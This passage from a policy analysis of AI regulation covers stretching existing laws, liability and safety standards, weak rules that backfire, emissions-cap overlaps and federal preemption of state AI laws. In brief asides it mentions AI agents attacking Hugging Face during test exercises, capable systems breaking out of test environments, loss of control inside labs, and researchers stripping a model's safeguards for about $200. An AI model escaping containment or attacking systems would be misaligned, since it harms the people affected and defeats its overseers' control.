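In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. It never finished the rule, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. No court had ruled on whether the act allowed such reports. Because the scheme rested on an executive order, a new president could end it without the vote in Congress needed to repeal a statute.

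### Keeping a law's purpose or replacing it

The four-question test gives mixed results for all three regimes.

| | EU AI Act, applied to internal tests | Supply-chain statutes, applied to Anthropic | Defense Production Act, applied to AI reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the harm trigger the law? | Doubtful for unreleased models | The courts disagree | Yes for industrial capacity, less clearly for safety |
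| Does the law bind the actor who can prevent it? | Yes, the developer | It binds one supplier, though other models carry similar risks | Yes, the developer |
| Does the remedy repair or deter the harm? | Fines could deter, but a sales ban would not stop an experiment | It removes Claude, but not the general risk of unreliable AI | It informs officials and does little else |
| Can the institution judge the matter? | It can demand access, but its powers are new | It can test models, but it was also a party to the dispute | It could collect reports, but had little experience of judging AI risk |

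The table leaves out whether an extension keeps the law's original purpose. It does if the reason lawmakers gave for passing the law also explains the new use. Cardozo's ruling on the Buick easily meets this test, because the old exception for poison and the new one for cars both protected people from a maker's carelessness. The 2023 reporting rule meets it in part. A designation that punishes a company for its opinions would fail, since Congress wrote the designation laws to prevent tampering.

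A law's purpose can be an unreliable guide, because lawyers can usually describe it broadly enough to win. "Protecting national security" would cover almost anything the Pentagon does. "Stopping suppliers from secretly tampering with sensitive systems" is closer to what Congress discussed in 2010, and it excludes much more. A narrow description from the time the law was passed is therefore a better test than a broad one.

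Extending a law to a new harm creates uncertainty even when the extension keeps the law's purpose, because judges settle the boundaries one case at a time and companies have to guess where they will fall. For example, Judge Chhabria's market dilution theory is based on copyright's usual aim of encouraging people to create, but developers still can't tell whether it makes their training illegal. This uncertainty tends to shrink as courts issue more rulings.

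When officials use an existing law for a purpose other than its own, a court may throw out the whole measure, leaving the government with neither the extended power nor a new law. Officials also lose time they could have spent asking the legislature for a better law. In Anthropic's case, the litigation has lasted since March and produced two conflicting rulings.

The lost clarity harms other companies too. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The government later conceded that no statute allowed such a broad ban. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, the government's lawyers told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon and even, under a general licence, to write software for a national security system. By then, several law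 firms had suggested that contractors reconsider their dealings with Anthropic.

CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the appeals court's ruling leaves contractors less certain of their position. CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in the case, so it is not neutral, but its concern is understandable. Software companies used to know that the label was for suppliers who might plant malicious code, but now they have to consider whether they could also receive it for refusing a contract term. They may respond by agreeing to terms they think are unsafe or by not selling to the government at all.

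## Can one instrument cover several harms, and do several get in each other's way?

A government could act on several AI harms at once by limiting how much computing power a developer can use, or by pausing the training of more capable models. The harms all depend on computing power, because frontier AI takes enormous amounts of it, and a handful of companies make most of the advanced chips. Either measure would leave people with weaker AI for longer, and weaker AI does less of people's work, gives criminals less help and is less able to break out of a test environment. Officials would avoid many legal arguments because they would not have to predict each harm or decide in advance which law applies to it.

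### Regulating the technology

Arbel, Tokson and Lin, in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, make the legal version of this argument. They want regulators to oversee how developers design, train and test AI systems, and to approve new ones before release. They give four reasons:

1. Many of the risks are inherent in the technology. A highly capable autonomous system is hard to predict wherever it runs.
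2. There are so many risks that passing a law for each would be slow and costly, and would probably leave gaps.
3. Developers can't make people use a general-purpose model only as intended. In one experiment, researchers spent roughly $200 to remove the safeguards from a model that had cost Meta an estimated $5 million to train.
4. New harms will appear that no legislator foresaw, and general oversight may catch them.

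The third reason is strong for misuse, because no agency can supervise everyone who downloads a model. The first reason is weaker for lost income. Arbel and colleagues argue that advanced AI threatens jobs by its nature, which is probably true. But if an examiner finds that a model can do a clerk's work, there is no design fault to correct, because customers want the model for that ability. The examiner can refuse approval or let the clerk lose the job, and neither choice compensates the clerk.

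Arbel and colleagues would combine general oversight with laws aimed at particular harms, such as AI-based fraud, and they see a role for lawsuits. Their argument is about what harm-by-harm laws miss, so it supports adding a broad instrument to the narrow ones.

In *AI Is Not A Product*, Leicht objects to harm-by-harm rules because they can't weigh trade-offs. The knowledge and teaching skill that make a model a good tutor also make it useful to a criminal. But fraud experts look only at fraud, unions look only at jobs, and a court that finds a developer liable gives it no credit for the people its system has helped.

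Suppose a model brings $50 billion of benefits and does $2 billion of damage in each of five fields. Its net benefit is $40 billion. But if five agencies each reject any product that does more than $1 billion of damage in their own field, all five will reject the model.

Separate instruments don't have to work that way. If each agency instead charged a corrective tax of $2 billion, the developer would owe $10 billion and would still release the model as long as it could collect more than that from the benefits. Leicht's complaint therefore applies mainly to pass-or-fail tests, though it also applies to taxes and liability when much of the benefit goes to people who never pay the developer.

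Leicht is more convincing about harms that build up across many products. If smartphones and social media have damaged teenagers' mental health, no single phone or app did it, and a regulator who examined them one by one would have approved nearly all of them. AI's effect on employment may be similar.

Leicht would rather regulate inputs, meaning the companies that build AI and the control of data, chips and models, but this still takes several policies. Leicht's list includes transparency rules for developers, private oversight, ways to share the gains, rules about who can use advanced models, and work on keeping AI under control. Leicht also accepts that some scams, job losses and crimes will happen anyway, which may be harder to accept for people who lose their jobs.

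### What would a pause leave untouched?

A pause in training would leave existing models in use. Freelance writers' earnings fell within months of ChatGPT's release, and companies could go on replacing staff with today's models for years. Criminals could keep using weights they had already downloaded. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were doing test exercises, so a ban on new training runs might not have stopped them. A limit on all AI computing, including everyday use, would cover these cases, but it would also restrict the use of AI in hospitals and schools.

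A pause could also be very expensive. Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that stopping for a year costs $500 billion in lost benefits, such as medical research that arrives a year late. If the pause halves $20 billion of AI-assisted fraud, it saves $10 billion. If it delays 1 million job losses that would each cost a worker $15,000 a year, it saves those workers $15 billion, though much of that is a transfer from other people. Together, these savings are at most $25 billion, a twentieth of the cost.

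The answer changes if the pause makes a catastrophe less likely. Lowering the chance of a $100 trillion disaster by one percentage point is worth $1 trillion, and the pause breaks even at half a percentage point. So although a pause would slow all three harms, the case for it depends almost entirely on how likely a catastrophe is and how much a year's delay would help. The delay helps only if people use the time to make AI safer and developers elsewhere don't catch up. If chips pile up and training methods improve during the pause, the first models released afterward could improve on earlier ones by more than usual.

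Harms that share a cause may still need separate instruments. Cars cause crashes, smog and traffic jams, and a ban on driving would end all three. Governments mostly use seat belts, catalytic converters and congestion charges instead, because each reduces one of the harms while letting people keep driving. Restricting the cause itself makes more sense when the cause has little value, or when nobody knows how to reduce the harm any other way.

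Unemployment insurance can prevent much of the poverty from AI automation, and access rules can prevent some of the crime committed with capable models. But nobody yet knows how to make a highly capable system reliably safe, so a broad limit on AI is easier to justify as protection against loss of control than against poverty or crime.

### Liability and regulation together

In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Steven Shavell finds that using liability and safety regulation together is generally better than using either alone, because each makes up for the other's weakness. In his model, the regulator doesn't know how dangerous each company is, so it has to set one standard for all of them. Liability adjusts to each company's danger, but some companies expect to escape a lawsuit or can't pay for the harm they do.

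To see how, take the testing options from the earlier liability example. Without testing, the chance of harm is 10%. Basic testing costs $2 million and lowers it to 4%, thorough testing costs $4 million and lowers it to 1%, and exhaustive testing costs $8 million and lowers it to 0.5%. Suppose there are six developers. Four are large companies whose agents could each do $1 billion of damage, which each company could pay for. The fifth is a start-up with an equally dangerous agent but only $20 million in assets. The sixth company's agent could do at most $50 million of damage, which the company could pay for.

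| Policy | Four large developers | Start-up | Low-risk developer | Total cost of testing and expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability alone | Exhaustive | None | Basic | $156 million |
| Best single standard alone | Exhaustive | Exhaustive | Exhaustive | $73.25 million |
| Strict liability plus a standard | Exhaustive | Thorough | Thorough | $70.5 million |

Without liability, the regulator has to require exhaustive testing because most of the companies are dangerous. If the large developers face liability, they test exhaustively anyway, so the regulator can lower the standard to thorough testing and spare the low-risk company much unnecessary work. In Shavell's model, too, the best standard is generally lower when companies also face liability.

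Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson found another reason to combine liability with safety regulation in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1990). Under a negligence rule, a company may not know how much care a court will demand. Suppose thorough testing is best for a developer whose agent could do $100 million of damage, but the developer sees a 60% chance that a court would accept basic testing. Basic testing costs the developer $2 million plus a 40% chance of paying for $4 million of expected harm, for an expected total of $3.6 million. Thorough testing costs $4 million, so the developer chooses basic testing.

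A regulation that requires more testing can correct this. In Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson's model, the best legal minimum is below the best level of care, and liability makes up the difference. They concluded that the two instruments can be complements, although economists had usually treated them as substitutes.

### Compliance as a defence

That advantage disappears if a company can escape liability by meeting the standard. In the six-developer example, the large companies would then cut back from exhaustive to thorough testing. The total cost would rise from $70.5 million to $74.5 million, which is more than it would be under an exhaustive standard without liability.

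American courts generally treat compliance with a safety regulation as evidence of care but not proof of it, though Congress can change that. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a federal statute barred many state-law claims over medical devices that had passed the FDA's most thorough review. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let a patient sue a drug maker even though the FDA had approved the drug's label. A compliance defence is easier to justify when regulators understand a risk as well as the companies do, which is not yet true of frontier AI.

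The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would protect licensed auditors even more strongly. If a model caused a catastrophe, people could sue the auditor that assessed it only for a death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct. They would need clear and convincing evidence, and an auditor that had followed its legal duties and the official guidance would have a complete defence. Some protection is reasonable, because otherwise one disaster could bankrupt an auditor and few firms might take the work. But a careless auditor would then mainly have to fear losing its licence, so licensing officials would have to be good at spotting carelessness.

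### Safety rules and competition

Other safety rules, like licence applications, can burden small companies most and so concentrate a market. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg measured a similar effect in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023). Just after the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018, websites used about 15% fewer outside technology vendors for their European visitors. They were more likely to drop small vendors, and the vendor market became about 17% more concentrated.

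Concentration in the AI industry would help with some policy goals and hurt others. A few rich developers are easier to inspect than fifty small ones, and they can pay larger damages. But they can also charge more, which sends more of the gains from AI to their owners, and a government that depends on two or three suppliers may hesitate to punish any of them. Weakening the safety rule to protect competition would reduce safety. Antitrust law can block mergers without weakening the rule, though it can't make compliance cheaper for a start-up.

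### When a weak rule lowers safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, found that a safety rule can make a product less safe if it applies to only one firm in the chain. Their model has a developer that makes a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it, perhaps for hospitals. It runs in this order:

1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level for the developer, the specialist or both.
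2. The two firms bargain over how to split the revenue.
3. The developer chooses how safe to make the general system.
4. The specialist adapts the system and can make it safer.
5. The firms sell the product and share the revenue.

Either firm can walk away, and then both get nothing. In the simplest version, their payoffs are:

Developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

Specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

β₀ is the safety level when the developer hands the system over, and β₁ is the final level. Revenue is r for each unit of final safety, and δ is the developer's share of it. c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety is for each firm. The squares mean that each further improvement costs more than the last.

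In Laufer and colleagues' main example, r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1. If the firms split the revenue equally and there is no rule, each adds 0.25 of safety, and the final level is 0.5.

Now suppose the regulator requires only the specialist to reach a safety level of 0.49, which is below the product's current level. The specialist must then meet that minimum or leave the market, and it makes slightly more by doing all the safety work itself than by leaving. The developer knows this and spends nothing on safety. The specialist stops at the legal minimum, so the product's safety falls to 0.49.

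| Rule | Safety added by developer | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer must reach 0.5, specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The fall from 0.50 to 0.49 is tiny, but with these numbers any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 would lower safety to that minimum. A minimum of 0.38 would cut safety by about a quarter. A minimum below 0.375 would change nothing, and one somewhat above 0.5 would raise safety. Laufer and colleagues proved that in this version of the model, some weak rule on the specialist lowers safety however the firms split the revenue, as long as each gets a share.

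Rules for both firms can leave everyone better off. Without them, if the developer raised safety to 0.5, the specialist would raise it only to 0.75 instead of 1. The developer would then earn only 0.125, so it doesn't make the effort. The rules let each firm rely on the other's work, which may help explain why some AI companies ask for regulation.

The backfire occurs only if the specialist can make up for the developer's neglect. That seems plausible for a medical chatbot, where the specialist can add filters and warnings. It is less plausible for an AI model that could help someone make a pathogen, because the developer is better placed to deal with that. The analysis also assumes that customers pay more for safety and that the regulator enforces its rules perfectly. It does not cover loss of control inside a lab, where there is no specialist. Still, the result gives lawmakers who regulate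 AI's uses a good reason to consider what developers will stop doing in response.

### Overlapping policies under the EU emissions cap

Climate policy shows how one instrument can cancel another. The EU caps total emissions from its power stations and heavy industry, and companies trade permits within the cap. In 2013 the UK, then a member, added its own charge on fossil fuels burned in power stations, which reached about £18 per ton of carbon dioxide in 2015. Coal's share of British electricity fell from about 40% in 2012 to about 2% in 2019, partly because of the charge.

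But British power companies then needed fewer permits. Under a fixed cap, if Britain emits 10 million tons less, factories in Poland or Germany can use the 10 million spare permits, and total emissions stay the same. Economists call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down one part of a waterbed makes another part rise. The spare permits also lower the price. In *Green Promotes the Dirtiest* (2010), Christoph Böhringer and Knut Einar Rosendahl showed that adding a renewable energy quota to a cap can increase output from the dirtiest power stations, which gain the most from cheap permits.

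The EU has since weakened the effect. Since 2019, a reserve has taken in up to 24% of the surplus of unused permits in each year that the surplus was large. In 2023 the EU cancelled about 2.5 billion of the permits in the reserve. If permits freed by a national policy stayed in the surplus for four years, and the reserve took in permits at the full rate, it would take about two-thirds of them. But Rosendahl and others found that these rules can make a policy backfire. If a government announces a coal ban many years ahead, companies expect cheap permits later and save fewer now. The surplus shrinks, so the EU cancels fewer permits.

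A cap on computing power could create a waterbed effect. If Congress fixed the total amount available for frontier training and let companies trade shares of it, a state that restricted its own data centres would only move the training elsewhere. A federal tax on computing power would avoid this problem, because other companies would not necessarily use what one company gave up. A containment rule would still work under the cap, because it changes how carefully developers use their computing power, while the cap fixes only how much they use.

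### The cost of many laws

Each extra law takes up legislators' time, and Leicht warns that political capital for AI rules is limited. About one in eight of the AI bills that US state lawmakers introduced in 2025 became law. Suppose three bills, one for each harm, each have that chance independently. At least one would pass about 33% of the time, but all three would pass only once in 512 tries. A single package with the same one-in-eight chance would enact all three measures far more often, but it would enact none of them seven times out of eight.

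A package may well have worse odds than that, because people who oppose any one part may oppose the whole. The *Great American AI Act*, the discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026, was 269 pages long and covered everything from school lessons to catastrophic risk. Bullock joked that everyone hated it. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, made from the draft's Commerce Department provisions.

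Companies have to comply with every law that passes, but similar laws add less to their costs than different ones would. Bullock finds the transparency rules in the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois substantially identical, so a developer can probably write one safety framework for all three. Leicht is more worried about the EU AI Act, because one system may have to meet general-purpose, risk-specific and sector-specific requirements at once.

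Conflicting duties are harder to handle than repeated ones. In May 2025 a judge in the copyright litigation against OpenAI ordered the company to keep chat logs it would normally have deleted, including ones users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy promises. A law against misuse could cause the same conflict, since investigators want records and privacy laws often require companies to delete them. A single statute would not remove this conflict, but it could at least set one retention period.

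### Would a national law displace the others?

In the United States, the debate over one law or many is now about preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws* (Arroyo, 2025) reported that President Trump turned to an executive order after Congress had recently rejected a moratorium on state AI regulation. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which he signed on 11 December 2025, calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

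Under the order, a Justice Department task force challenges state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department lists the ones it considers onerous. States with laws on that list can lose some of their federal broadband money, so a dispute about AI could reduce broadband funding for rural households. The order also asked two federal agencies to look for grounds to override state rules on AI disclosure and on models' outputs.

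An executive order can't repeal a state law. The privacy group EPIC contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (2026) reported that states were regulating AI more six months after the order.

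Congress can displace state laws, and Obernolte and Trahan's two texts would use that power quite differently. The June draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. Trahan's office said in *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that states would keep their laws on product liability, copyright, labour, civil rights and privacy.

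Bullock thought the draft would still displace laws with quite different purposes. Courts tend to look at what a state law does, not how it is worded. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling certain meat because it functioned as an order to slaughterhouses, which federal law already covered. By the same reasoning, the June draft could have displaced a child safety law for chatbots if companies could comply only by changing how they trained their models. Bullock would preempt state laws narrowly, one issue at a time.

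The sponsors narrowed the preemption over seven weeks of feedback, according to Capitol Releases. The July bill covers only three subjects, all about catastrophic risk: what developers disclose, how they report incidents, and how outsiders audit them. States could still apply general laws, protect children, control their own use of AI and regulate the companies that deploy it.

| State law | June draft | July bill |
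|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois | Displaced | Largely displaced |
| California's AB 2013, which requires summaries of training data | Displaced | Probably survives |
| Child safety rules for chatbots | Some in doubt | Survive |
| Ordinary product liability and copyright law | Survive | Survive |
| A new state rule on containing dangerous experiments | Probably displaced | Unclear |

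The second row matters for other targets because authors could use those summaries to find out whether a developer had trained on their books. A national law on catastrophic risk does not need to remove that option. The last row is unclear because a containment rule does not concern disclosure, audits or reports. A state could argue that the bill still allows it to pass such a rule, but developers would surely disagree.

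Some useful protections could end up in neither federal nor state law. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that the July bill drops the June draft's whistleblower protections but keeps a channel through which the public can report incidents. An employee who uses the channel could be fired for it. State law may protect some of these employees, but protection for using a national reporting system shouldn't depend on where an employee lives.

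Obernolte and Trahan argue in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that AI's risks don't stop at state lines. This is a good argument for a federal minimum, because a state with weak rules endangers people elsewhere, but a weak one against letting California be stricter. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that the June draft would turn a minimum into a maximum. The better argument for a maximum is that one state's strict rule can raise costs for customers in other states, who had no vote on it.

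The Clean Air Act handles this conflict in two ways. States may generally set stricter limits than the national ones for factories. For new cars, only California may seek permission to set its own standards, and other states may copy them. Frontier models are more like cars than factories, because companies sell them across the country. A similar arrangement for AI would limit developers to two sets of rules and still let a state act if the federal rules fell behind. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that the midterm elections will not end the patchwork but could bring a federal standard.

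Laufer and colleagues' model suggests that preemption is risky without a strong federal rule. If Congress stopped states from regulating developers and did little to regulate them itself, states could act only on the companies that adapt and deploy AI. Weak state rules for those companies could then let developers do less safety work than before. The July bill partly avoids this by putting duties on developers, though the strictest duties cover only the very largest developers.

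The bill would also limit the federal government's choice of instruments. The bill's emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A repeat of the June 2026 export controls on Fable 5 would be unenforceable if officials cited such a risk as the reason. But the limit would not apply to officials who gave a different reason, such as distrust of a supplier.
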